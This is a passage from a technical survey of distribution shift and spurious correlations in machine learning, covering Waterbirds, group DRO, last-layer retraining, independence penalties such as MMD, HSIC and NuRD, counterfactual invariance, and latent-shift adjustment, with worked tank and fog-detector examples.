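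Koh and colleagues picked datasets where accuracy falls, so WILDS can't show how often it does. They left out shifts where the loss was too small, such as object recognition in the BDD100K driving videos across locations. They also rejected a dataset on police stops in New York. Accuracy in that dataset differed widely between racial groups, but training a model only on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not improve its accuracy on them, and the cause seems to be noisier data.

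A loss of accuracy does not identify the hidden variable. A new hospital can differ in equipment, procedures and patients all at once. The fall from 93% to 70% shows that at least one of these differences affects the network's accuracy, but researchers would have to vary them separately to find out which.

### Protecting the worst group

Waterbirds does vary one part. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds have the background one would expect:

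| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

This is the tank example with background in place of weather. Sagawa and colleagues record the background in training but give the network only the image. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), treats each combination of label and background as a group g and solves

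minimise max_g R_g[f] over f

where R_g[f] is the risk within the group. If the target contains the same groups in other proportions, then

R_Q[f] = Σ_g Q(g) R_g[f] ≤ max_g R_g[f]

so the worst-group risk is a limit on the risk under any such Q. This covers a change in how common the backgrounds are and a change in their link to the label. It requires that images within each group look the same in source and target, but it doesn't require the features to be independent of anything.

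In the tank example, a brightness detector gets every bright tank wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape detector scores 80% in all four groups, so it wins on this measure. If each group were a whole collection, the brightness detector would win instead, because it is 85% accurate even in its worse collection. DomainBed gave group DRO only the environments as groups, which may be why group DRO averaged 65.5% there, below ordinary training.

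A large network can fit every training image in Waterbirds. The loss is then zero in every group, so minimizing the largest group loss has no further effect. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on the network's weights or by ending training early.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
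| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The strong penalty that helps group DRO makes ordinary training fail on rare cases. Under this penalty, the ordinary network gets only 35.7% of its worst training group right, which matches 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Average accuracy barely changes, because getting all 56 wrong would lower it by only about 1.2 points over the 4,795 training images.

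In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ordinary training does better than this suggests. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the link between bird type and background varied, then tested each network again with the birds on plain grey.

| Training birds on the expected background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
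|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that never saw a bird in the wrong place had learned to recognise birds. It just gave the background too much weight in its final decision. (Johansson and colleagues had found the same with adversarially trained digits.)

The repair therefore takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they quote for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The features still contain information about the background, but the new last layer gives it little weight. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the rare group is blond men, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy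 from 46.9% to 88.3%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO.

If this carries over to the legend, a few photographs of tanks under the other kind of sky might have been enough. But the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of their ability to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy but misleading half and a harder but informative half. When the easy half predicted every training label and the harder half was a photograph of a car or truck, they couldn't recover the car-or-truck feature well from the network.

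Aligning source and target does much worse on such data. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), most of the adaptation methods tested on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and a version of Colored MNIST generalised poorly to the target, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's explanation is that matching overall feature distributions can align backgrounds instead of birds, as the work of Zhao and colleagues would predict.

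These remedies work on Waterbirds but hardly at all on DomainBed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) attributes the difference to the kind of clue involved. A background or a colour is a simple clue whose link to the label changes a lot, whereas DomainBed's environments differ in subtler ways that involve many features at once. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that the remedies work on Waterbirds simply because someone had already identified and labelled the hidden variable. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels at least for tuning, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would handle a variable that nobody recorded.

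### Missing columns in tables

Most of the datasets above contain images, which often show nearly everything that determines their labels, whereas a table contains only the variables somebody chose to record. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind. They say that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, and warn that findings about algorithms may not hold when P(Y|X) changes.

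A missing column can make P(Y|X) differ between datasets. Suppose a model predicts from income whether a household receives food stamps, but savings also affect who receives them and the table leaves savings out. If fewer households at a given income have savings in one state than in another, P(Y|X) will differ between the two states.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (*When Shift Happens*, 2025) think such hidden variables explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat. When U affects both inputs and label, there may be no useful invariant predictor. In the fog example, the only exactly invariant predictor ignores the detector's response and gives every patch a 20% chance of containing a pedestrian. Reddy and colleagues prove that good generalization under such shifts requires learning relationships specific to each environment.

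They demonstrate the problem with a regression in which Y rises with X in every environment but falls with X in the pooled data. For instance, X might average 0, 10 and 20 in three cities while Y averages 0, −10 and −20, with Y rising by 1 for each unit of X within a city. A line fitted to all the data would slope downwards. In their experiment, IRM, REx and group DRO got the direction wrong, as did ordinary regression. Adding the environment's average X as a second input recovers the right slope, since in the city example Y = X − 2 × (city's average X).

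The same reasoning could explain a finding by Nastl and Hardt, which Reddy and colleagues cite. Across 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available column did better in both source and target than models restricted to likely causes of the label. The additional columns may have helped, even if they don't cause the label, because they carry information about missing columns.

It is less certain whether missing columns explain what Liu and colleagues found. One can describe any change in P(Y|X) between two states as a change in a hidden variable U, since U can be the state itself. Food stamp rules also differ between states, and a new rule is a value of U that the training data never contained. Adding the suspected column would test the explanation. If savings are the cause, P(Y|X) should differ much less between states once the table includes them.

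### When better source accuracy means better target accuracy

On many benchmarks, including the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the models that are most accurate on the source are also the most accurate on the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Researchers often take it as a sign that models seldom rely on unstable features, because relying on them should raise accuracy on the source and lower it on the target.

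Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the popular benchmarks, which in their view don't contain the kind of shift that would make an unstable feature harmful and so can't measure robustness to it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, also by Salaudeen and colleagues, states that a benchmark can measure this robustness only if the misleading link between feature and label reverses or becomes much weaker in the target.

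In the tank example, brightness remains the better clue as long as more than 80% of the target images fit the old pattern. A benchmark in which 90% of them do would rightly rank the brightness detector higher for that target, but it wouldn't test what happens when the pattern no longer holds. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that loses little accuracy in a new city may still rely on the weather, if weather and pedestrians are linked in much the same way there.

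Even then, the information may be in the data. In the 90% target, the brightness detector gets every exception wrong, while shape still gets 80% of them right. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for such exceptions automatically. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the target images, in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. A search through thousands of images could find a few such subsets by chance, so it matters that the images in each one are similar in content. Someone still has to examine the images to identify the hidden variable.

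### What large pretrained models still pick up

Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, disagrees with what he says his field tends to assume, that very large and varied training sets could make the problem go away.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested how well a network could identify which dataset an image came from. They trained it on a million images from each of three large general-purpose training datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several samples from a single dataset and trained a network to tell the samples apart, but it could only memorise individual images.

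They also tried every choice of three from six collections. Sixteen of the 20 combinations gave more than 80%. The other four, with scores from 62.8% to 72.1%, are exactly the ones that contain both DataComp and LAION, which are drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The network therefore seems to detect something about where the images originated, which could as easily be their subject matter as any trace of the camera.

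Liu and He's most relevant result for pretrained models came from a network that they trained on the pooled images without labels and then froze. A linear layer on its features identified which collection an image came from 78% of the time, so the features are far from independent of the source. This dependence does no harm by itself, because a predictor trained on the features may ignore the source, as the retrained last layers did with backgrounds. The source becomes a shortcut if most examples of some label come from one collection, as with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect images.

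The evidence on backgrounds is more direct. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for nine broad classes. Placing the object on a random background lowered the network's accuracy to 86%, from 92% when only the object was visible. Retraining the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved both figures. Retraining it did less to change the network's preference for texture over shape. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, the share classified by shape rose from 21% to 34% when they retrained the last layer on repainted images, and to 81% when they trained the whole network on them. Lighting is harder to test in this way because darkness also removes information.

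Models that combine vision and language also use shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL on images with misleading clues, then tested them on kinds of clue that the fine-tuning had left out. Both models did better on the new kinds when the training included more such images, but they also did worse on ordinary images. The researchers suspect that the models had been using shortcuts on those images. If so, this is the same trade-off as giving up brightness in the tank example.

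## Choosing which independence to enforce, 2021 to 2026

A car maker that logs the weather for its training frames knows which variable it wants to keep out of the detector's features, even if the car never receives the log. It can add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the dependence between the features and the weather U. But independence from the weather can mean three things:

Φ(X) ⊥ U

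Φ(X) ⊥ U | Y

Y ⊥ U | Φ(X)

Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The first line is marginal independence, and the second is conditional independence given the label. The third is the condition for an invariant predictor, with each kind of weather as an environment.

### The tank detector under each condition

In the tank example, 95% of tank images and 5% of the others are cloudy, and shape is right 80% of the time in any weather. Most cloudy images contain tanks, so the shape feature reports more tanks under cloud:

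Cloudy: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

Sunny: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

| Feature kept | Φ(X) ⊥ U | Φ(X) ⊥ U given Y | Y ⊥ U given Φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | No: 77% against 23% | Yes: reports 80% of tanks and 20% of empty scenes in any weather | No: a report means 98.7% under cloud, 17.4% in sun |
| Brightness | No | No | Yes: brightness already reveals the weather |

Marginal independence would make the network discard the right feature and would also ruin the detector. A detector that must report tanks equally often under both skies can't avoid errors, just as when label proportions differ between domains. Here it is wrong on at least 45% of the training images.

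Here the wrong feature, brightness, meets the third condition. Shape met it earlier, when the environments were two collections of photographs with equal shares of tanks. Now the environments are the two kinds of weather, and brightness never varies within either one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in Colored MNIST in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. If an engineer splits the images by colour, the two environments have no images in common, and a network can learn a separate rule for each.

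Only conditional independence favours shape here. That is no accident, but it isn't a general rule either.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a requirement on single images. Let X(u) be the image the camera would have recorded if the weather had been u and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

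f(X(u)) = f(X(u′)) for all u and u′

Nobody can photograph the same moment in two kinds of weather, so engineers can't directly check whether a prediction would stay the same if only the weather changed. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out which independence an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. That independence depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

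Tanks and weather both cause the image. The part of the image that the weather doesn't affect can still be correlated with the weather, but only because tanks and weather are correlated. This correlation disappears among images with the same label, so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ U given Y.

In product reviews, the text X causes readers to vote a review helpful (Y), and the nuisance U is how upbeat the text is. Suppose that book buyers write more upbeat reviews and also vote more generously. If a review's level of detail is unrelated to its mood, a predictor based on detail satisfies f(X) ⊥ U. But among reviews with many votes, a vague one probably came from book buyers and is therefore probably upbeat. Detail and mood are then related given the label, so a penalty on that dependence would discourage the model from using detail, even though it is a good feature.

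The exception is when the link comes from selection, for instance because the dataset includes only some reviews. If the mood also adds no information about helpfulness beyond that link, the condition to enforce is again independence given the label. Experiments on synthetic data in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) agree with this. The marginal penalty did better when a hidden common cause produced the link, and the conditional penalty did better under selection.

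*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) extends the argument to cases where engineers did not record the nuisance and know only the environment E, such as the clinic.

| How the data arise | Example | Condition on invariant features |
|---|---|---|
| Label and nuisance cause the input | Eye disease and room lighting affect a photograph of the retina | Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
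| Input causes the label, and a hidden factor affects label and nuisance | Review text and helpful votes | Φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Input contains causes and effects of the label | A battery of medical tests | Y ⊥ E given Φ(X) |

This partly explains why no method won the large comparisons. Most benchmark tasks belong in the first row, and Wang and Veitch point out that the evaluations often left out methods that enforce that row's condition. Colored MNIST also belongs in the first row. Invariant risk minimization, which suits the third row, failed on a simplified version of Colored MNIST once Wang and Veitch let the share of each label differ between environments.

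The choice of penalty affected the results in experiments by Veitch and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. They tossed a coin for each review, marked the words "the" and "a" according to the result, and selected reviews so that the coin was correlated with the score. When they then switched the marks, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, which was the right one for this task, and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. In a second test, the model had to predict from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, and the nuisance was sentiment. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

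### Reweighting before the penalty

Marginal independence becomes usable again if weather and label are unrelated in the training data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, arrange this with weights:

w(y,u) = P(y) P(u) / P(y,u)

In the tank example, cloudy tanks and sunny empty scenes each get a weight of 0.25/0.475, or 0.53, while sunny tanks and cloudy empty scenes get 0.25/0.025, or 10. After weighting, half the images in either weather contain a tank, and the shape feature indicates a tank in 50% of the images in each, so it passes, but brightness still fails. The effect resembles that of Dietterich's coin toss, but only if the variable was recorded and every combination of weather and label occurs in the data.

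The full objective is

minimise Σ_i w_i loss(h(Φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²_w

Here h is the final classifier, and MMD²_w is the weighted maximum mean discrepancy between the features of images with U = 0 and those of images with U = 1. Maximum mean discrepancy is the kernel distance used in domain adaptation.

With unlimited data, reweighting alone would be enough. With 1,000 tank images, the effective sample size is about 190 by the usual rule of thumb, so the weighted loss is noisy. The penalty narrows the set of functions that training can choose from. For linear models, Makar and colleagues show that it limits the coefficients along the direction in which the average input differs between the two values of U. The best predictor doesn't use that direction, so the penalty doesn't rule it out. Makar and colleagues assume that whatever the label contributed to an image can always be fully recovered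 from the image.

Their main medical test used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance. They dropped healthy women from the training data until 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

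| Training | Shifted test data | Same link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal penalty, no weights in training | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combination performs best under shift and barely reduces performance otherwise. In the last column, the ordinary network scored 15 points below the weighted one even though it could use the shortcut, with a standard error of about 6 points over five runs. Poor training therefore probably explains some of its deficit under shift.

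The conditional penalty should also have worked, since disease and sex both affect the X-ray. It compares images within each label, and Makar and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard to estimate from small training batches. For example, a batch of 64 tank images would contain fewer than two sunny tanks on average.

### Nuisance-randomized distillation

A predictor that satisfies marginal independence on reweighted data can still lose accuracy when the distribution shifts. For example, a tank detector might be right 90% of the time under cloud and 60% of the time in sun, whether or not a tank is present. On balanced data it reports a tank in half the images in either weather, so its reports are independent of the weather. But when it reports a tank, the chance that one is there is 90% under cloud and only 60% in sun. If the army moves somewhere with no clouds, the detector's accuracy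 drops from 75% to 60%.

The method of Puli and colleagues, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), closes this gap. Its first step produces data in which label and nuisance are unrelated, either with the weights above or by generating new images. Its second step looks for features that, together with the label, are independent of the nuisance:

maximise E[log p(Y | Φ(X))] − λ I(Y, Φ(X); U)

Both terms refer to the randomized data. I is mutual information, which is zero only when the label and features are jointly independent of U. A second network, the critic, estimates it during training. Joint independence requires both Φ(X) ⊥ U and Y ⊥ U | Φ(X). Puli and colleagues first tried the second condition alone, but background features, such as brightness in the tank table, satisfy it, and training can get stuck on them.

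If only the link between the nuisance and the label changes, a predictor that meets the joint condition has an average log-probability at least as high as one that ignores the input. Among predictors that meet the condition, the one whose features are most informative about the label on the randomized data is best for every possible link.

NuRD can also handle a nuisance with very many values, such as part of an image. Puli and colleagues mixed X-rays from two collections so that 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one and 90% of the healthy ones from the other, then reversed this pattern in the test data. They used the border of each image, which lies outside the lungs, as the nuisance. Ordinary training reached 89% accuracy on held-out images with the original pattern but 37% on the test data, while NuRD with weights reached 75% on the held-out images and 61% on the test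 data. On a version of Waterbirds, again with the border as the nuisance, NuRD raised test accuracy from 66% to 83%, compared with 90% for a network trained on balanced data.

The version that generated images did much worse, scoring 41% on the X-rays and no better than guessing on real bird photographs. Even 61% is modest when guessing gives 50%, though the X-rays were only 32 pixels wide and the border can't capture everything a scanner does to the image of the lungs.

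### Measuring dependence with kernels

MMD compares two groups, which is fine for "cloudy" and "sunny" but awkward for visibility in metres. Makar and colleagues suggest the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) for nuisances with more values. It uses one kernel k to measure how similar two feature values are and another, l, for two values of the nuisance:

HSIC = E[k(z,z′) l(u,u′)] + E[k(z,z′)] E[l(u,u′)] − 2 E[k(z,z′) l(u,u″)]

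The pairs (z,u), (z′,u′) and (z″,u″) are three independent examples. HSIC is positive when examples with similar weather tend to have similar features. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only when weather and features are independent.

A penalty on covariance is simpler but can miss strong dependence. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 in clear air and −3 or 3 in fog, with all four values equally likely. Its average is 0 in both conditions, so its covariance with fog is 0, even though fog can be identified exactly from its absolute value. HSIC is 0.12 with the Gaussian kernel used earlier for MMD and with l equal to 1 when two examples have the same weather and 0 otherwise. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) recreates this situation in gene activity data, using a pattern that averages zero but is three times as strong in one tissue as in the others. A covariance penalty failed at every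 strength, and adding a normalised form of HSIC solved the problem.

Conditional independence is harder to enforce. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* first uses kernel regression to remove what the conditioning variable explains, then computes HSIC on the residuals. An earlier kernel criterion needs three regressions, two of which must be refitted for every training batch. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) needs only one, fitted before training starts.

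### What the penalties miss and what they cost

A predictor can still respond to the weather after training has reduced the measured dependence to zero. Consider a feature that records whether brightness and shape agree. In the original tank data, they agree in 77% of cloudy images and 77% of sunny ones, so the feature is marginally independent of the weather. But if the weather changed and the tank stayed where it was, brightness would flip and shape would not, so the feature's value would change every time.

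Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same two-coin construction and prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would change its answer. They also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant function can use only inputs that the nuisance doesn't affect, so if the nuisance affects every input, as fog affects every pixel, only constant functions are invariant.

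"Almost all" here refers to models with arbitrary parameters, and optics constrains the parameters for camera images, so the result may not apply to them. For instance, the edge filter in the Philco tank recogniser gives the same output when every pixel brightens by the same amount. The halved rate of changed labels in Veitch and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the right penalty helps in practice. But Fawkes and Evans show that passing an independence test is not proof.

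Penalties can also remove good features. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) shows that even the right features can depend on the domain given the label, if the objects within a class differ between domains. For example, people carry umbrellas in rain, so a feature that accurately describes a pedestrian's outline will differ between wet and dry days.

Fog causes a worse problem. In the fog example, the detector responds strongly to 95% of pedestrians and 10% of empty patches in clear air, but to 40% and 5% in fog. Conditional independence requires the same rates in both kinds of weather. To find 95% of pedestrians in fog, the detector would have to report a pedestrian in 92% of the empty patches. Otherwise, it would have to match the foggy rates in clear air by ignoring 58% of the strong responses there. Enforcing marginal independence is no better. Weather and label are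 already unrelated in this example, so all of Makar and colleagues' weights equal 1, but weak responses make up 73% of the clear patches and 88% of the foggy ones. The penalty would therefore discourage the use of the response itself. They assume that the image preserves everything the label contributed, which is false when fog hides people.

Balancing the data first is not the same as deleting the link between weather and label from the causal diagram, according to *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024). The balanced data may fit neither the old diagram nor the intended one, so a penalty derived from the intended diagram can be wrong. Makar and colleagues avoid this by assuming a diagram in which only the label and one nuisance variable produce the image.

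### Editing the nuisance directly

If engineers can change the nuisance in an input, they don't need an independence condition as a substitute. They can penalise the difference between the model's outputs for the original and the edited version:

L = L_prediction + λ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

Wang and Veitch prove that this gives the best counterfactually invariant predictor, whichever way causation runs, if the edits cover every value of the nuisance and change nothing else. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) applies such a penalty to a model that generates sound for video, with colour as one of the nuisances. The penalty works when an edit is available, but the paper reports that its fallback for unknown nuisances fails. However, simulated fog may hide a distant pedestrian in the edited image, and the penalty then pushes the detector towards giving the same answer whether or not the pedestrian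 is visible.

Edits can also correct a model that has already been trained. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) rewrite each input once for every value of the shortcut and average the model's answers. In the tank example, when the shape indicates a tank, an ordinarily trained detector gives 98.7% for the cloudy version and 17.4% for the sunny one. The plain average is 58%, which is too low but still correctly above 50%. Weighting each answer by how often its weather occurs among training images with that shape gives 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%, exactly what shape alone implies. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights ranks the inputs correctly if the model has learned the training distribution and the edits are perfect.

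They tested six language models on grading solutions to maths problems, where the user's stated opinion was the shortcut. After fine-tuning with a 95% link between that opinion and the correct grade, the models averaged an AUROC of 0.062 on test data with the link reversed, so they nearly always ranked wrong solutions above right ones. Averaging over edits raised this to 0.725, slightly above the 0.688 from training on balanced data. When fine-tuning covered only the answers, not the problem text, balanced training was clearly better, at 0.791 against 0.676. Without any fine-tuning, the same models scored only 0.113, so they had apparently already learned to agree with the user. Averaging raised that score to 0.609.

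A third use is testing. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generated 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and measured a classifier's loss on all of them. To check the method, they added a bias that raised the scores of female patients, in three steps. The ordinary loss, on real images, barely changed until the third step, going from 0.444 to 0.445, 0.443 and 0.502. The average loss over the generated versions rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. But even without the added bias, the classifier did much worse on generated images (0.594) than on real ones (0.444). Either it already relied on age and sex or the generator makes poor X-rays, and the figures are consistent with both. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also checking the generator and testing on outside data.

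### When the detector should use the weather

All these methods assume the detector should ignore the weather, which can be a mistake under a pure latent shift, where only the frequency of fog changes. In the fog example, a detector that takes the weather as an input needs no correction, because the chance that a pedestrian is present despite a weak response stays at 13.6% in fog and 1.4% in clear air.

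The table gives results for 1,000 patches from the target, half of them foggy and 200 with a pedestrian. A miss is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing.

| Detector | Missed pedestrians | Braking for nothing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weather, trained on the source | 65 | 60 | 1,295 |
| No weather, corrected for the new share of fog | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Receives the weather | 5 | 440 | 535 |

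The corrected detector in the middle row gives the right probability for every response, but it does worse than the detector that receives the weather as input, because it brakes every time, even in clear air.

The tank example seems to suggest the opposite, since a detector that relies on the weather falls to 5% accuracy when the link between weather and tanks reverses. Puli and colleagues' theory reconciles the two examples. If the nuisance is available in use, the best predictor in their setting takes it as an extra input but is trained on data in which nuisance and label are unrelated. It can then use the weather to interpret the image without treating the weather as evidence of a tank. In the tank example, shape is equally reliable in sun and cloud, so this detector follows shape and stays at 80% accuracy. In the fog example, it learns to treat a weak response more cautiously in fog.

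This detector's probabilities can still be wrong. In the town where people walk to work through the morning fog, pedestrians appear in 60% of the foggy images, so a weak response in fog means a 49% chance of a pedestrian, while the detector estimates 13.6%. The car would still brake, because both figures are above the 5% threshold. If the detector ignored the weather, it would estimate 2.1% and the car would drive on.

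## Learning when the hidden variable was never recorded, 2021 to 2026

Without a weather log, engineers can't group images by weather directly. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) tried to recover the groups from the training data alone. They first trained an ordinary model, then searched for the split of the training examples on which it most strongly violated the invariant risk minimization (IRM) condition. Finally, they trained an invariant predictor as if someone had recorded that split.

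In the two tank collections, brightness matches the label 95% and 85% of the time, and shape matches it 80% of the time in both. If the collections are shuffled together, an ordinary detector relies on brightness, so the worst split for it puts the images where brightness matches the label in one environment and the exceptions in the other. Dark always means "tank" in the first environment and never in the second, while shape is right 80% of the time in both, so IRM would rely on shape.

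That is the right answer only because of how the collections arose. Another pair of collections could have produced the same shuffled images:

| | Brightness matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of collections | 95% and 85% | 80% and 80% |
| Second pair of collections | 90% and 90% | 85% and 75% |
| Shuffled images from either pair | 90% | 80% |

If the two clues' errors are independent within each collection, every combination of clues and label is equally common in both shuffled sets. But in the second pair, brightness is the stable clue, and the same procedure would discard it however many images it had. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *ZIN* that invariant features cannot be learned from mixed data without environment labels, further assumptions or additional information. Their method uses auxiliary variables, such as the time or place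 of each recording, to find the split.

Under a latent shift the task is different: the engineer has to find the new share of fog and correct for it.

### The adjustment formula

Start with an easier case, in which the engineers logged the weather in the source and have only unlabelled images from the target. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the correction as follows:

Q(y|x) = Σ_u Q(y|x,u) Q(u|x)

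= Σ_u P(y|x,u) · P(x|u) Q(u) / Q(x)

= Σ_u P(y|x,u) · P(u|x) · [Q(u)/P(u)] · [P(x)/Q(x)]

The second line applies Bayes' rule to Q(u|x) and then uses the assumption that everything given U is the same in source and target. The third applies Bayes' rule to P(x|u). The last factor doesn't depend on the label or the weather, so we can drop it and rescale at the end:

Q(y|x) ∝ Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x) Q(u)/P(u)

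Only Q(u) is still missing. The confusion-matrix correction for label shift can supply it, with the weather in place of the label.

In the fog example, the detector gives a weak response to 88% of foggy patches and 73% of clear ones, counting patches with and without pedestrians. In the unlabelled target data, 80.5% of responses are weak. If q is the new share of fog, then

0.88 q + 0.73 (1 − q) = 0.805, so q = 0.075 / 0.15 = 50%

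For a weak response, the formula then gives:

| | Fog | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| P(u given weak), from the source | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| P(pedestrian given weak, u) | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| Q(u)/P(u) | 10 | 0.53 |
| Product for "pedestrian" | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Product for "no pedestrian" | 0.515 | 0.488 |

The products for "pedestrian" add up to 0.088, and all four products add up to 1.091. Dividing the first sum by the second gives an 8.1% chance of a pedestrian, which is the correct value for the target. Importance weighting left it at 2.1%.

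The estimate of q is fairly noisy because dividing by 0.15 magnifies any error in the share of weak responses. With 1,000 target patches, q could plausibly fall between about 34% and 66%, and the chance of a pedestrian between 6% and 10%. The car should brake at any of these values if its threshold is 5%. The correction also needs no retraining. For another town, the engineer estimates a new q and applies the formula again.

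### Concepts and proxies in place of the log

Without a weather log, P(u|x) and P(y|x,u) are unknown too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover them from two further variables in the source data. The proxy W is a noisy indicator of U with no other link to the rest of the data. The concept C is a summary of the input that contains everything the input reveals about the label once U is known:

W ⊥ (X, C, Y) given U

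Y ⊥ X given C and U

In their medical example, X is the raw health record, C is a physician's summary of it, U is the patient's income, and W is the region where the patient lives. In the camera example, C might be an annotator's short description of a patch, and W might be a humidity sensor's reading.

A small invented case shows how these can replace the log. Consider only the patches that annotators described as "blurred upright shape". Half come from fog, where 60% contain a pedestrian, 80% have low contrast and 90% come with a "damp" reading. In clear air the figures are 10%, 30% and 20%. The engineers don't know any of this. They see only the following totals, as shares of all these patches:

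| Contrast and sensor reading | All patches | Patches with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Low, damp | 39% | 21.9% |
| Low, dry | 16% | 3.6% |
| High, damp | 16% | 6.1% |
| High, dry | 29% | 3.4% |

Write each column of totals as a two-by-two matrix, with contrast in the rows and the sensor reading in the columns. Call the matrix for all patches A and the one for patches with a pedestrian B. Because contrast, sensor and label are independent once the weather is known, both matrices factorise:

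A = F G and B = F Λ G, so A⁻¹B = G⁻¹ Λ G

Each row of G gives the sensor's readings in one kind of weather, and the diagonal matrix Λ contains the share of pedestrians in each. F combines the contrast with the frequency of each kind of weather, and it cancels. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are therefore the pedestrian rates, and its left eigenvectors, scaled to add up to one, are the sensor's rates. Here the eigenvalues come out as 0.6 and 0.1, and the eigenvectors as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), exactly the hidden figures. (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues arrange the matrices slightly differently, but the factorisation is the same.)

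The calculation doesn't show which kind of weather is fog, but this doesn't matter because the adjustment formula sums over all of them. The remaining quantities follow from linear equations. For instance, 70.9% of the low-contrast patches have a damp reading, so the foggy share f of these patches satisfies 0.9 f + 0.2 (1 − f) = 0.709, which gives f of about 73%.

The method works only if X and W take at least as many values as U, every kind of weather in the target also occurs in the source, and the matrices are invertible. The label must still depend on the weather once the concept is known. A perfect concept would violate this condition, because if the annotators always recognised a pedestrian, the pedestrian rate for each description would be the same in all weather. The eigenvalues would then coincide, and the eigenvectors would no longer be unique.

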